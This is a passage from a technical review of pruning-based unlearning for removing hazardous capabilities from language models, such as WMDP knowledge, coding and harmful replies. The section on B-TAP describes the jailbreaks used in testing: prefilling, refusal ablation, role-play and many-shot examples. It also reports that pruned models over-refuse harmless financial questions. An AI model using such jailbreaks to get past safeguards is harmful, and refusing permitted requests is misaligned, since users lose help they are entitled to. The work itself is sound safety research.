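One forward and one backward pass over a batch of examples gives this value for every weight. Lee et al. take its absolute value, because a connection with a large effect in either direction may be useful in later training.

To remove a capability, a developer needs the sign of each weight's score as well as its size. The predicted change in the forget loss from deleting a weight is −w_i g_i, so deletion should raise the loss when the score w_i g_i is negative and lower it when the score is positive. A developer who used absolute values could delete weights that were suppressing the hazardous ability. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, therefore keep the sign when scoring weights on harmful replies, and take absolute values only when looking for weights that ordinary tasks need.

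Keeping the sign cannot make up for the missing curvature, because the signed prediction consists only of the gradient term. In the table of correct answers above, when the correct answer is 1.0, it predicts no damage from a deletion that raises the loss by 1. When the correct answer is 0.8, it predicts that the deletion will improve the neuron's performance, so a developer following the sign would keep a weight that should be deleted. Signed scores can also cancel when averaged over examples. A weight that raises the probability of one hazardous fact and lowers that of another may score close to zero, even though it carries information about both.

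Some methods use the gradient to score whole neurons. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) describes DEPN, which removes neurons according to their accumulated gradient on private text.

### Wanda and neuron activations

Wanda, the method of Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, needs no gradients at all. It scores the weight that connects input j to output i of a layer as

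S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over the sample text. Deleting the weight removes the product of W_ij and input j from the layer's output, so the total squared change is exactly S_ij². This is the same layer error that SparseGPT minimises. Sun and colleagues show that SparseGPT's score reduces to S_ij² when one keeps only the diagonal of the layer Hessian and leaves out a small constant that SparseGPT adds for numerical stability. They call Wanda a "renaissance" of Optimal Brain Damage, because it applies the older method's diagonal score to the output of each neuron instead of the training loss.

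The input term matters in large language models because a few inputs can be about 100 times as strong as the rest. Wanda compares weights only with others that feed the same output, and it gets all the input strengths from a single forward pass. It can compute its scores 300 times faster than SparseGPT can. In a test that deleted half the weights of LLaMA-7B, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda, 54.9% with SparseGPT and 46.9% with deletion by size.

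To remove a capability, an engineer can compute the score once on forget text and once on retain text. *ConceptPrune* (2024) adapts Wanda to remove concepts from image generators. Si and colleagues compute the score using only the words in the model's replies, since unsafe behaviour appears there and not in the user's prompt.

Wanda has a serious limitation in this role, because its score cannot show whether a strong signal makes the hazardous answer more likely, makes it less likely or has no effect on it. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distance Is Not Enough* that the gradient of a weight always contains the strength of its input as a factor. The other factor is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. SNIP uses both factors, but Wanda uses only the input strength. Dividing Wanda's forget score by its retain score also cancels |W_ij|, so every weight on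 the same input gets the same ratio. Chen and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the ratio of input strengths by the weight's size.

Pochinkov and Schoots score whole neurons by how far their activations, or outputs, depart from zero, which they regard as the default value. With z for a neuron's activation, their four measures over a body of text are:

- **Frequency:** the share of cases in which z is above zero
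- **Mean absolute activation:** the average of |z|
- **Root mean square:** the square root of the average of z²
- **Standard deviation:** how much z varies around its own average

The choice of measure can change the ranking. A neuron that outputs 10 on one word in a hundred and zero otherwise has the same mean absolute activation, 0.1, as a neuron that always outputs 0.1. But its root mean square is 1 instead of 0.1, and its standard deviation is almost 1 instead of zero. A neuron tied to a rare subject may resemble the first. In tests on removing coding ability, the choice made little difference for feed-forward neurons in Meta's OPT models, but a substantial difference in Galactica, another Meta family. Mean absolute activation was the most reliable overall.

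These measures need only forward passes and one number per neuron. They leave out the weights that carry the neuron's output to the rest of the layer, so a very active neuron with tiny outgoing weights can score high even though deleting it changes almost nothing. Pochinkov and Schoots use the ratio of each neuron's importance on the forget set to its importance on the retain set, which partly solves this problem because any fixed outgoing weight affects both equally. However, the ratio still doesn't show how much damage the deletion will do.

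### SalUn and WAGLE choose weights for fine-tuning

A score can also select weights to train instead of weights to delete. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) select the weights where the gradient of the forget loss is largest in magnitude. They then run an ordinary unlearning method, such as training on random labels, on only those weights. They chose this over pruning because the right pattern of deletions is hard to find and a sparse model may perform worse.

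SalUn's score uses only the gradient, not the weight's size, which makes sense for selecting weights to train. A weight of 0.001 with a steep gradient is a good target for training because a small update can change the forget loss. Setting that weight to zero would barely change the loss. A SalUn mask used as a list of weights to delete would therefore include some whose deletion has little effect.

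Fan and colleagues report that SalUn came within 0.2% of full retraining when forgetting random images from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. It also stopped an image generator from producing nearly all of the targeted harmful images. According to the theory in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026), such masks reduce damage to what the model should retain by suppressing weak components of the unlearning gradient that can interfere with it.

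WAGLE adds the retain loss to the score. Jia and colleagues ask how the forget loss would change if one weight changed slightly and the model then readjusted to keep its retain loss as low as possible. The exact answer involves the inverse of the retain Hessian. They replace that Hessian with one constant, γ, for every weight, and arrive at

S_i ∝ w_i g^F_i − (1/γ) g^R_i g^F_i

The first term is the SNIP score on the forget set, and the second estimates the effect of the readjustment. WAGLE ranks weights by the absolute value of S_i.

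The derivation is second-order, but the computation uses only gradients. The value of γ can decide the ranking. For WMDP, Jia and colleagues set γ to one millionth. A weight of 0.1 then gets most of its score from the SNIP term only if its retain gradient is smaller than one ten-millionth. For most other weights of that size, a high score probably means that both losses are sensitive to the weight, which would not make it a good candidate for deletion.

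The derivation also assumes a small change to the weight. Jia and colleagues write the change as a fraction μ of the weight and drop the terms in μ² because μ is small. Deleting the weight corresponds to μ = −1, where μ² is as large as μ in magnitude, so the formula is a poor estimate of what pruning would do. This does not undermine WAGLE's own results, because WAGLE uses its scores only to choose which weights to fine-tune.

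As a mask for fine-tuning, WAGLE works well. Jia and colleagues tested it on Zephyr-7B with gradient difference, an unlearning method that raises the forget loss while lowering the retain loss:

| Weights that fine-tuning could change | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.9% | 44.0% | 58.2% |
| All | 33.9% | 34.8% | 44.6% |
| Those chosen by Wanda | 55.1% | 38.7% | 50.9% |
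| Those chosen by WAGLE | 32.2% | 30.4% | 55.3% |

The Wanda mask in this comparison came from ordinary compression, which picks weights without regard to the forget set. Its poor result suggests that scoring weights by general importance is a poor way to find where hazardous knowledge can be changed. The comparison does not test Wanda scores computed on hazardous text.

### Which methods are second-order

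Of the removal methods discussed here, only ZK-APEX deletes weights using both the gradient and the curvature terms of the forget loss. Even there, the curvature in the experiments comes from the empirical Fisher and not from actual second derivatives. The other methods keep part of the 1989 idea:

| Method | Score uses | Curvature | Effect on chosen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZK-APEX | weight size, forget gradient and curvature | Fisher estimate | deletes them and adjusts the rest |
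| Selective Synaptic Dampening | ratio of Fisher values | Fisher estimate | shrinks them |
| Wanda | weight size and input strength | exact, but only for a layer's output | deletes them |
| SNIP | weight size and gradient | none | deletes them |
| Neuron activation measures | activations | none | deletes whole neurons |
| SalUn | forget gradient | none | fine-tunes them |
| WAGLE | weight size and both gradients | one constant for all weights | fine-tunes them |

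*SIMU* (2025) uses second-order information at a different stage. It identifies neurons that contribute strongly to the forget set, then applies a second-order unlearning update only to those neurons, without deleting them.

Maheri and colleagues designed ZK-APEX for a privacy problem. A company sends a model to customers' phones, each phone adapts the model to its owner's data, and the company later wants to remove the influence of some of the original training examples. The company computes the score for each weight,

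S_i = −g^F_i w_i + ½ C_ii w_i²

where C_ii is the curvature estimate, and sends out a list of the highest-scoring weights. Each phone deletes them and adjusts the remaining weights with the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula, using curvature from its owner's data. The phone also produces a cryptographic proof that it has followed the procedure. The score itself contains nothing about the data to be kept, so protection for that data comes entirely from the adjustment.

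The team tested this on an image classifier and on OPT-125M, a small language model that they had fine-tuned on several programming languages. The forget set for OPT-125M was a sample of code in the language Scala, and the data to protect was code in Rust. They deleted 2% of the weights in its feed-forward layers:

| | Accuracy on Scala forget set | Accuracy on Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65.3% | 77.4% |
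| After deletion alone | 61.9% | 71.6% |
| After deletion and adjustment | 61.8% | 75.6% |
| After retraining without the forget set | 61.5% | 77.3% |

The adjustment recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy on Rust without restoring accuracy on the forget set. On the image classifier, it recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. The aim was to match a model that had never trained on the particular examples in the forget set, and such a model can still predict most Scala code. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence that the full score can remove a whole capability.

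Maheri and colleagues also make assumptions about the cross terms that may not hold elsewhere. Their expansion leaves out the curvature between pairs of deleted weights. They argue that the curvature between deleted and surviving weights is moderate because different modules interact little on the forget set. This argument does not cover weights in the same module, and the method deletes a few percent of the weights in every feed-forward layer, so most deleted weights have surviving neighbours in their own module. If weights within a module interact strongly, adjusting the surviving weights to protect one ability could also partly restore the deleted one. They suggest restricting the adjustment to directions that do not affect the forget loss, but leave this for future work.

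## Choosing which parts to delete and how many

To decide what to delete, a developer needs a forget score and a retain score for every part of the model. The developer also has to choose which text to calculate the scores from, how large each part should be, how to combine the two scores, how often to recalculate them and when to stop deleting.

### Choosing the text

Scoring can only find the parts of a model that the forget text activates. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning without a retain set, checked how many of WMDP's cybersecurity questions the matching forget text covers. A keyword search put coverage at 46%, but only one of five sampled matches was a genuine overlap. A more realistic figure is about 10% to 15%, though this estimate is rough because the sample was so small. A developer who scores weights on this text could easily miss much of the knowledge that the questions test.

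The neurons selected depend on the format of the text as well as its subject. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) listed the highest-scoring neurons for several subjects in six language models. Two lists made from different samples of the same subject and format shared 61% to 67% of their neurons on average. When one list came from multiple-choice questions and the other from written answers, they shared only 35%. Scoring neurons on a forget set of multiple-choice questions will therefore select some that deal with the format rather than the subject.

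*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in two small Llama models. Deleting one attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within an attention layer, lowered scores on both WMDP and MMLU almost to the level of guessing, while the average on three other language tests held up. The head apparently helped the models answer multiple-choice knowledge questions on any subject, so the low WMDP score was not evidence that the models had lost hazardous knowledge.

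The retain text should exclude examples of the target ability, or the retain score will protect the parts that the developer wants to delete. Pochinkov and Schoots removed text labelled as coming from GitHub from their general text before pruning coding ability, and think a more thorough clean-up would have improved their results. They also tried sample sizes between a thousand and a million word predictions. Larger samples made the pruning more selective but took proportionally longer, and they settled on 100,000. Their method needs a dataset that neatly captures the unwanted ability, and they note that such a dataset is often unavailable.

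### Selective pruning of coding ability

Pochinkov and Schoots tested most of these choices in early experiments. They chose coding as the capability to remove because it is a powerful skill with good datasets and little risk in a research setting. The forget set was code from GitHub, and the retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text. They ranked feed-forward neurons by the ratio of mean absolute activation on the two sets, deleted the top 2%, recalculated the scores and repeated this 50 times, until no feed-forward neurons were left. After each round they measured how often the model's top guess for the next token was right.

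In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model tested, coding accuracy had fallen by about 35% of its original value when general accuracy had fallen by 5%, so most of the coding accuracy remained. By the time coding accuracy had fallen by about 80%, general accuracy was down by 20%, and few developers would release a model with that much general damage.

The next table compares deleting feed-forward neurons with deleting attention neurons, which are the individual values inside an attention head. It gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between the fall in coding accuracy and the fall in general accuracy:

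| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Pythia gave the weakest result for feed-forward neurons. It was the only one of these models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make abilities harder to separate by spreading them across more neurons, but now suspect that it makes neurons more specialised. This is only a hypothesis, because the model families differ in other ways.

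Separation was also harder when the two abilities were similar. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages worked less well than removing code while keeping general text. Separating weapons-related virology from ordinary virology is probably more like the Python task.

In one of two comparisons with other unlearning methods, Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT2-Large to reduce toxic comments. The share of toxic comments fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, and perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.5. An earlier fine-tuning method had reduced the share from 4.8% to 0.8% with the same rise in perplexity. The starting points differ, and 0.3% is only three comments in a thousand, so the comparison shows at most that pruning was competitive.

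The other comparison removed single classes from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes:

| Method | Accuracy on rockets | Accuracy on other classes | Accuracy on mushrooms | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 89.8% | 94.7% | 89.8% |
| Selective pruning | 0.0% | 89.4% | 3.0% | 89.5% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 0.0% | 88.9% | 0.0% | 88.6% |
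| Retraining without the class | 0.0% | 90.1% | 0.0% | 90.0% |

Pruning kept slightly more of the other classes than Selective Synaptic Dampening did, but left a trace of the mushroom class.

Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that pruning is more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour instead of hiding it. Because of the cost, they did not retrain the pruned models to test this, and they leave that test to future work.

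Chen and colleagues later applied selective pruning to hazardous knowledge in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The WMDP cybersecurity score fell from 58.3% to 51.5%, losing about a fifth of its margin over guessing, while MMLU fell from 78.8% to 76.4%. The contrast with the coding results suggests that hazardous knowledge is harder to isolate in neurons than a broad skill is, although the models and measures also differ.

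### Single weights and attention heads

Deleting a neuron removes everything it does. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* examined two neurons in Gemma-2b, a small Google model, that responded strongly to programming keywords. Both also responded to numbers, so deleting them to remove coding could damage arithmetic as well.

Deleting single weights allows a finer choice. Orgad and colleagues deleted between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. This greatly reduced harmful replies, even with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past safety training. Deleting the next-ranked weights, or random weights of similar size, did not have the same effect. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks, so the deletion had disrupted their ability to write harmful replies, not the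 knowledge behind them. In a control experiment, the same method could not separate factual knowledge from other abilities. Removing hazardous knowledge may therefore take many more deletions and do more damage.

Attention heads are much larger units, and a model has few enough of them to test by experiment (Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024). Bair and colleagues switched off a random group of heads in each of 100 runs and recorded the model's accuracy. They then used Lasso, a form of regression that assumes only a few heads matter, to estimate the effect of each one. Deleting the top five heads for mathematics cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 40.6 percentage points, while the average on four general tests fell by one point.

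Pochinkov and Schoots had much less success with removing whole heads. On a more lenient accuracy measure, the largest gap between the drops in coding and general accuracy in OPT-1.3B was 15.1 points for heads and 65.6 for feed-forward neurons. This may be partly because they scored heads by averaging the activations within each one, whereas Bair and colleagues measured the effect on the task. The difference in tasks may also contribute, since a single error can spoil the answer to a maths problem but barely changes average next-token accuracy.

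Bair and colleagues could not repeat their earlier success when they tested on WMDP. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found only weak signs that particular attention heads supported hazardous knowledge, and none of their methods greatly lowered the WMDP score.

### Whole experts

Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces a feed-forward layer with many smaller networks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight per token, plus one that processes every token. Experts are easy to delete, and engineers can score them by counting how often the router selects them on the forget and retain text.

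Experts rarely correspond to single subjects. Zhou and colleagues found that a subject's most important neurons cluster in certain experts, but that those experts also serve other subjects. When they selected the top 1% of neurons, the 10% of experts with the most selected neurons contained 53% to 84% of them, depending on the model. Deleting those experts would leave the rest of the selected neurons in place and remove others that the model needs for other subjects.

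Neurons inside the experts are a more precise target. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the top 10% of expert neurons for code, scores on two programming tests fell to 0.4% or less in all six models. Deleting a random 10% never lowered any test score by more than 16 points. They tested each deletion only on tasks from the same subject, so the experiment shows that the models need these neurons for coding, but it doesn't show whether other abilities survive without them.

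*Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) reports that an engineer can delete half of a model's experts with almost no loss of coding ability by using code data to choose which ones to delete. This is the reverse of capability removal, because it keeps one ability and lets the others decline. The paper also notes that expert pruning fails badly when researchers test the pruned model across all subjects, which is the harder standard that removing a hazardous capability has to meet.

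A few experts are essential to everything a model does. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has several thousand experts, had a perplexity of 59.86 on Wikipedia text after three particular experts were deleted, compared with 8.71 after three others were deleted. A developer who looked only at forget scores could delete essential experts by mistake.

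In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) rank experts by how much more often the router selects them on hazardous text than on general text. They warn that setting the top experts to zero would severely damage general ability, so their method, REX, copies them instead. During further training, hazardous text can change only the copies, and general text can change only the original experts. The developer then deletes the copies.

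On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this training and deletion lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 62.9%. The rest of the knowledge was in parts the team had not deleted, including the original experts. Applying RMU to the remaining model lowered the score to 32.4%. MMLU was then 77.2%, down from 82.4% in the original model.

Jin and colleagues also ran a control on another model, Intern-S2. Deleting the copies lowered its biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, but deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%. The training had therefore moved some hazardous knowledge into the copies, though most of it stayed elsewhere.

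Other methods fine-tune selected experts and keep them in the model. *SEUF* (2024) got better results from unlearning in the single most relevant expert than in several. According to *GRIP* (2026), such training can teach the router to send hazardous questions to other experts, which leaves the knowledge in place. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) adds that when experts are active on forget text and inactive on retain text, fine-tuning changes them a lot and the retain text does little to limit the damage. However, these experts are the best candidates for deletion, provided that the retain text covers everything the developer wants to keep.

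### Combining the two scores

Three weights are enough to show how the choice of rule changes what a developer deletes. The saliencies below are half the curvature times the square of the weight:

| Weight | Value | Forget curvature | Retain curvature | Forget saliency | Retain saliency | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |
| B | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
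| C | 0.1 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 100 |

Ranking by **forget saliency alone** selects B. Deleting B damages the unwanted ability the most, but it damages the model's other abilities almost as much.

**The difference** ranks A first, which is the best single deletion here, but it ranks B second. Deleting A and B adds 2.2 to the forget loss and 1.05 to the retain loss, whereas deleting A and C adds 1.1 and only 0.051. The plain difference weights forget loss and retain loss equally. If the developer doubles the retain saliency before subtracting, B's score becomes −0.8 and B is no longer selected.

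**The ratio** selects C, although deleting C does little to remove the hazardous capability and almost no harm to the others. Ratios are also unreliable when the retain saliency is close to zero. An error of 0.001 in C's retain saliency could halve its ratio. Pochinkov and Schoots add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and its size can change the ranking. Adding 0.01 here gives ratios of 16.7 for A and 9.1 for C, so A comes first.

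Ranking by the ratio makes most sense when the developer can accept only a fixed increase in retain loss, because it orders weights by how much forget loss rises per unit of added retain loss. A limit of 0.06 would allow both C and A to be deleted. Ranking by the difference makes more sense when the number of deletions is limited.

Orgad and colleagues use a set difference. They list the weights with the highest forget scores, then remove from that list any that also score among the highest on the retain set. The two scores don't need a common scale, but the result depends heavily on where the lists end. For example, removing the top retain weight from the top two forget weights leaves only A, while removing the top two retain weights leaves nothing. Orgad and colleagues choose both cut-offs using separate validation data.

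Chen and colleagues compare ranks instead of raw scores. On a Llama model with one billion weights, they first multiplied each weight's size by its ratio of input strengths and deleted the top 3% of feed-forward weights. This made the model useless, because the list was dominated by the largest weights, which all of the model's abilities depended on. Deleting the same share by rank left the model with a usefulness score of about 0.4, compared with about 0.6 for a model never trained on the forget set.

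### One pass or several

The main reason to rescore a model's components after each round of deletion is that a backup component looks unimportant until the main one is deleted. The backup then becomes active, so rescoring can reveal it.

Pochinkov and Schoots compared scoring neurons once with rescoring them between rounds of deletion on OPT-1.3B. For small deletions, scoring once did slightly better, though the gap was close to the statistical error. For large deletions, coding accuracy with scoring once sometimes rose again as they deleted more neurons.

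Bair and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they deleted five heads from Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how many percentage points the model lost on each target ability:

| Ability | Heads scored once | Heads rescored after each deletion |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| Programming | 17.0 | 20.0 |
| Swearing | 59.9 | 87.5 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 |

Losses on general tests were about the same or smaller with rescoring, but rescoring needed 5,120 evaluations of the model, compared with 1,024 for scoring once.

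Rescoring after single deletions still cannot find two components that fully duplicate each other. Deleting either one alone has no effect on accuracy, so neither is selected. Switching off random groups of heads can reveal such a pair, because some groups will contain both.

### When to stop

Pochinkov and Schoots deleted every feed-forward neuron to map the whole trade-off. For practical use, they suggest stopping when retain accuracy has fallen by a set maximum or forget accuracy by a set minimum.

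Another option is to stop when the pruned model does no better on the forget set than a model that never learned it. Chen and colleagues did this with TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. They measured extraction strength, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model can reproduce more of an answer from a short opening:

| Share of feed-forward weights deleted | Extraction strength | Usefulness |
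|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.163 | 0.544 |
| 1% | 0.107 | 0.520 |
| 3% | 0.062 | 0.408 |
| 10% | 0.038 | 0.143 |
| Model never trained on the facts | 0.060 | 0.593 |

They stopped at 3%, the smallest share at which the pruned model roughly matched the untrained model, and advise against deleting more than the target requires. But by then usefulness was already about 30% below the untrained model's. If no amount of pruning meets both the forget target and the retain limit, the developer needs a better way to choose weights, or a different method. For hazardous capabilities, developers usually have no untrained model to compare with, so the nearest equivalent is a score at the level of guessing.

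The damage can also be sudden. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in Llama-2-7B to reduce toxic comments. After one round, MMLU had fallen only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second round, MMLU was zero and perplexity was above 100,000. They suspect that the second round removed a few critical neurons with very large activations. The share of comments above the toxicity threshold stayed at zero throughout, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have missed the damage.

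Some attention heads are just as critical. Deleting a single one from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its mathematics score by 81 points and its score on general tests by 38. Bair and colleagues identify these "universal heads" in advance and do not delete them. It is also sensible to prune in small steps, test both abilities after each step and keep a copy of the previous version.

A forget score can rise after a successful deletion. Zhou and colleagues deleted neurons important for medical questions from Qwen1.5, and its accuracy on a medical test rose from 14.6% to 46.4%. The original model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and the deletion only shifted its answers towards "yes" and "no".

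## Checking whether only the hazardous capability has gone

A pruned model can do badly on hazardous requests because it has lost the hazardous capability, lost a more general one, or started refusing to answer. To tell these apart, a developer has to compare the model with versions pruned in other ways and test the other capabilities that the pruning is most likely to have damaged.

### Curves, controls and neighbouring abilities

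A single pruned model shows only how much hazardous and general ability was lost at one level of pruning. Suppose one method removes 80% of the hazardous ability and 5% of general accuracy, while a gentler one removes 60% and 1%. To rank them, we need to know how much general accuracy the gentler method would lose if it also removed 80% of the hazardous ability. Researchers therefore prune a model to many different levels and plot the loss of hazardous ability against the loss of general accuracy. If the two abilities depend on the same weights, they fall roughly in proportion and the points lie near a straight line. If they are separable, the hazardous ability falls steeply while general accuracy barely changes, so the curve bends sharply.

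A developer also needs to know whether deleting the same number of other weights would have had the same effect. Orgad and colleagues tested this with random deletions. For each of the model's weight tables, they sorted the weights their method had deleted into 20 groups by size, then randomly chose an equal number of other weights from each size range to delete instead. These deletions changed neither the harmfulness of the model's replies nor its benchmark scores.

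Random deletion is a weak control because most individual weights in a large model have almost no effect. In a stricter control, Orgad and colleagues kept the top-ranked weights and deleted the same number ranked just below them. This also made replies less harmful, but by less than deleting the top-ranked weights did, and the difference was larger under stronger attacks and in larger models. In Llama-3.1-8B the difference was modest, and deleting the next-ranked weights did more damage to instruction following. The ranking is therefore somewhat useful, but harmful replies also depend on lower-ranked weights.

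As with RMU and virology, benchmarks of general ability can miss damage to abilities close to the one being removed. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* describes pruning a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy, here meaning a model's tendency to accept a user's false claims. Standard benchmark scores stayed largely intact, but the pruned models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. The researchers found this only because they tested for it, and they had not used this ability to choose which weights to prune. A developer can put some neighbouring abilities in the retain set, but should hold others out for testing.

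Researchers can also use such tests to choose settings. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, edited weights so that models would stay honest when told to lie. They rejected any setting that raised perplexity by 15% or more, or that noticeably reduced honesty when the model was told to be honest. They also checked true and false statements separately, because a model that just started answering "true" more often would look more honest on half of the questions. This separate check would have revealed the kind of shift that raised Qwen1.5's medical score after pruning.

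Researchers can also look for damage inside the model. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examines how pruning affects two known circuits, groups of components that each carry out a particular computation. The experiments cover only GPT-2 small, with 117 million weights, and do not test whether circuit damage affects ordinary language tasks.

### B-TAP and harmful replies

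Orgad and colleagues have studied selectivity in the most detail. Their method, Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), uses the signed gradient score and the set difference described earlier. They tested it mainly on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The forget set contained 412 harmful requests with replies that each model had written after a jailbreak, and the retain set contained 412 ordinary instructions with their answers.

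They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automatic classifier that scores a reply from 0 to 1. A reply must be both willing and specific to score high. These models normally refuse harmful requests, so the tests used jailbreaks. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant reply and the model continues it. In refusal ablation, the attacker deletes weights that support refusal.

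The next table shows how far harmfulness fell under both attacks together, when pruning could cost the model no more than 5 or 10 percentage points on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge:

| Model | Up to 5 points lost | Up to 10 points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 82.3% | 97.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after preference training | 83.1% | 94.1% |
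| OLMo-3-7B, before preference training | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12.2% | 39.7% |

These results come from validation requests in the same collection as the pruning examples. On a separate collection, the final deletions were less effective against the same two attacks. Llama's score fell only by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 with 14 billion weights and 0.46 with 32 billion. Because this test used new requests and supplied different opening words, it is a better guide to what an attacker could get from the pruned models.

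B-TAP worked better against most attacks that change only the prompt. Harmfulness fell by more than 99% in all three models when the attack combined translation with role-play instructions. Another attack fills the prompt with invented examples of a model complying with harmful requests. With 256 examples, pruning cut the harmfulness score from 0.286 to 0.021 in Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 0.425 to 0.239 in Llama. With 16 examples, the pruned Llama model scored slightly higher than the original.

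The effect also carried over between types of harm. Orgad and colleagues chose weights using requests about one type, leaving out any that also involved a second type, and then tested the pruned model on the second type. Deleting weights chosen using malware examples substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The lists of weights for different harms overlapped considerably, while a harmful list and a TriviaQA list barely overlapped. However, B-TAP excludes weights that matter for ordinary instructions before it deletes anything, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

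The settings for Llama suggest that harmful and ordinary abilities share many important weights. B-TAP listed the top 0.004% of weights for harmful replies, then took off the list any that were also in the top 0.07% for ordinary instructions. It deleted the remaining weights, roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model, so most of the weights first listed must have been important for ordinary instructions too. Orgad and colleagues also point out that the deleted weights are necessary for harmful replies but not sufficient, because a model with only those weights left cannot function.

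The deleted weights are spread across more layers for harmful replies than for refusal. Removing refusal took deletions in only five to seven consecutive layers, or 11% to 16% of the model. For harmful replies, Llama needed deletions across half its layers to match the full effect, and in both Qwen models no half of the layers was enough.

### What pruned models can still do

Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. The first four rows below use prefilling to get past refusals, and the last row does not:

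| | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen 14B before | Qwen 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Requests for an explanation refused | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

The models largely kept both abilities, although Llama raised many more false alarms. But without prefilling, they refused almost every request for an explanation, so an ordinary user would lose this ability even though the weights still support it. This makes the pruned models poor tools for content moderation, one of the uses Orgad and colleagues have in mind for models that understand harm without producing it.

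General abilities declined less. TriviaQA accuracy fell by four points in both of these models, and the largest drop on the wider set of benchmarks was in instruction following. Orgad and colleagues attribute some of this to the models refusing too often, since a few of the deleted weights normally suppress refusal.

This caution was much more obvious on harmless questions about financial advice, a subject in which models learn to refuse some requests. The share of questions that Llama answered in full fell from 86.4% to 12.1%, and outright refusals rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered about nine in ten questions in full, but the share of replies containing an apology rose from zero to 73.0% for the 14-billion-weight model and from zero to 45.9% for the larger one.

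### Alignment training and model size

How well B-TAP works depends on how the model was trained. It reduced harmfulness by 47.5% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 92.2% in the version further trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both figures are for prefilling alone, with at most five points lost on TriviaQA.

OLMo-3-7B allows a more detailed comparison because its developers released versions from several stages of training. One stage teaches the model to imitate good replies, and the next, preference training, teaches it to favour the better of two replies. When applied to the version from the imitation stage, B-TAP worked mostly by making the model refuse more, and much of the benefit disappeared once an attacker disabled refusal. Most of the benefit survived this attack in the version that had also been through preference training. Mistral-7B-Instruct,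 which follows instructions but had no explicit safety training, showed little separation.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training gathers the weights critical to harmful replies into a smaller, more separable set. The evidence fits, but each later model version has also had more training of every kind, and they acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could establish the cause. They also found that separation improved with size in the Qwen2.5 family. It was absent at 1.5 billion weights, came with damage to other capabilities at 7 billion, and was best at 14 and 32 billion.

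These results are encouraging for developers who want to prevent harmful replies from large, aligned models. They are less relevant to hazardous knowledge, which a model learns mostly from its original training text. The experiments give no evidence that alignment training makes such knowledge easier to isolate.

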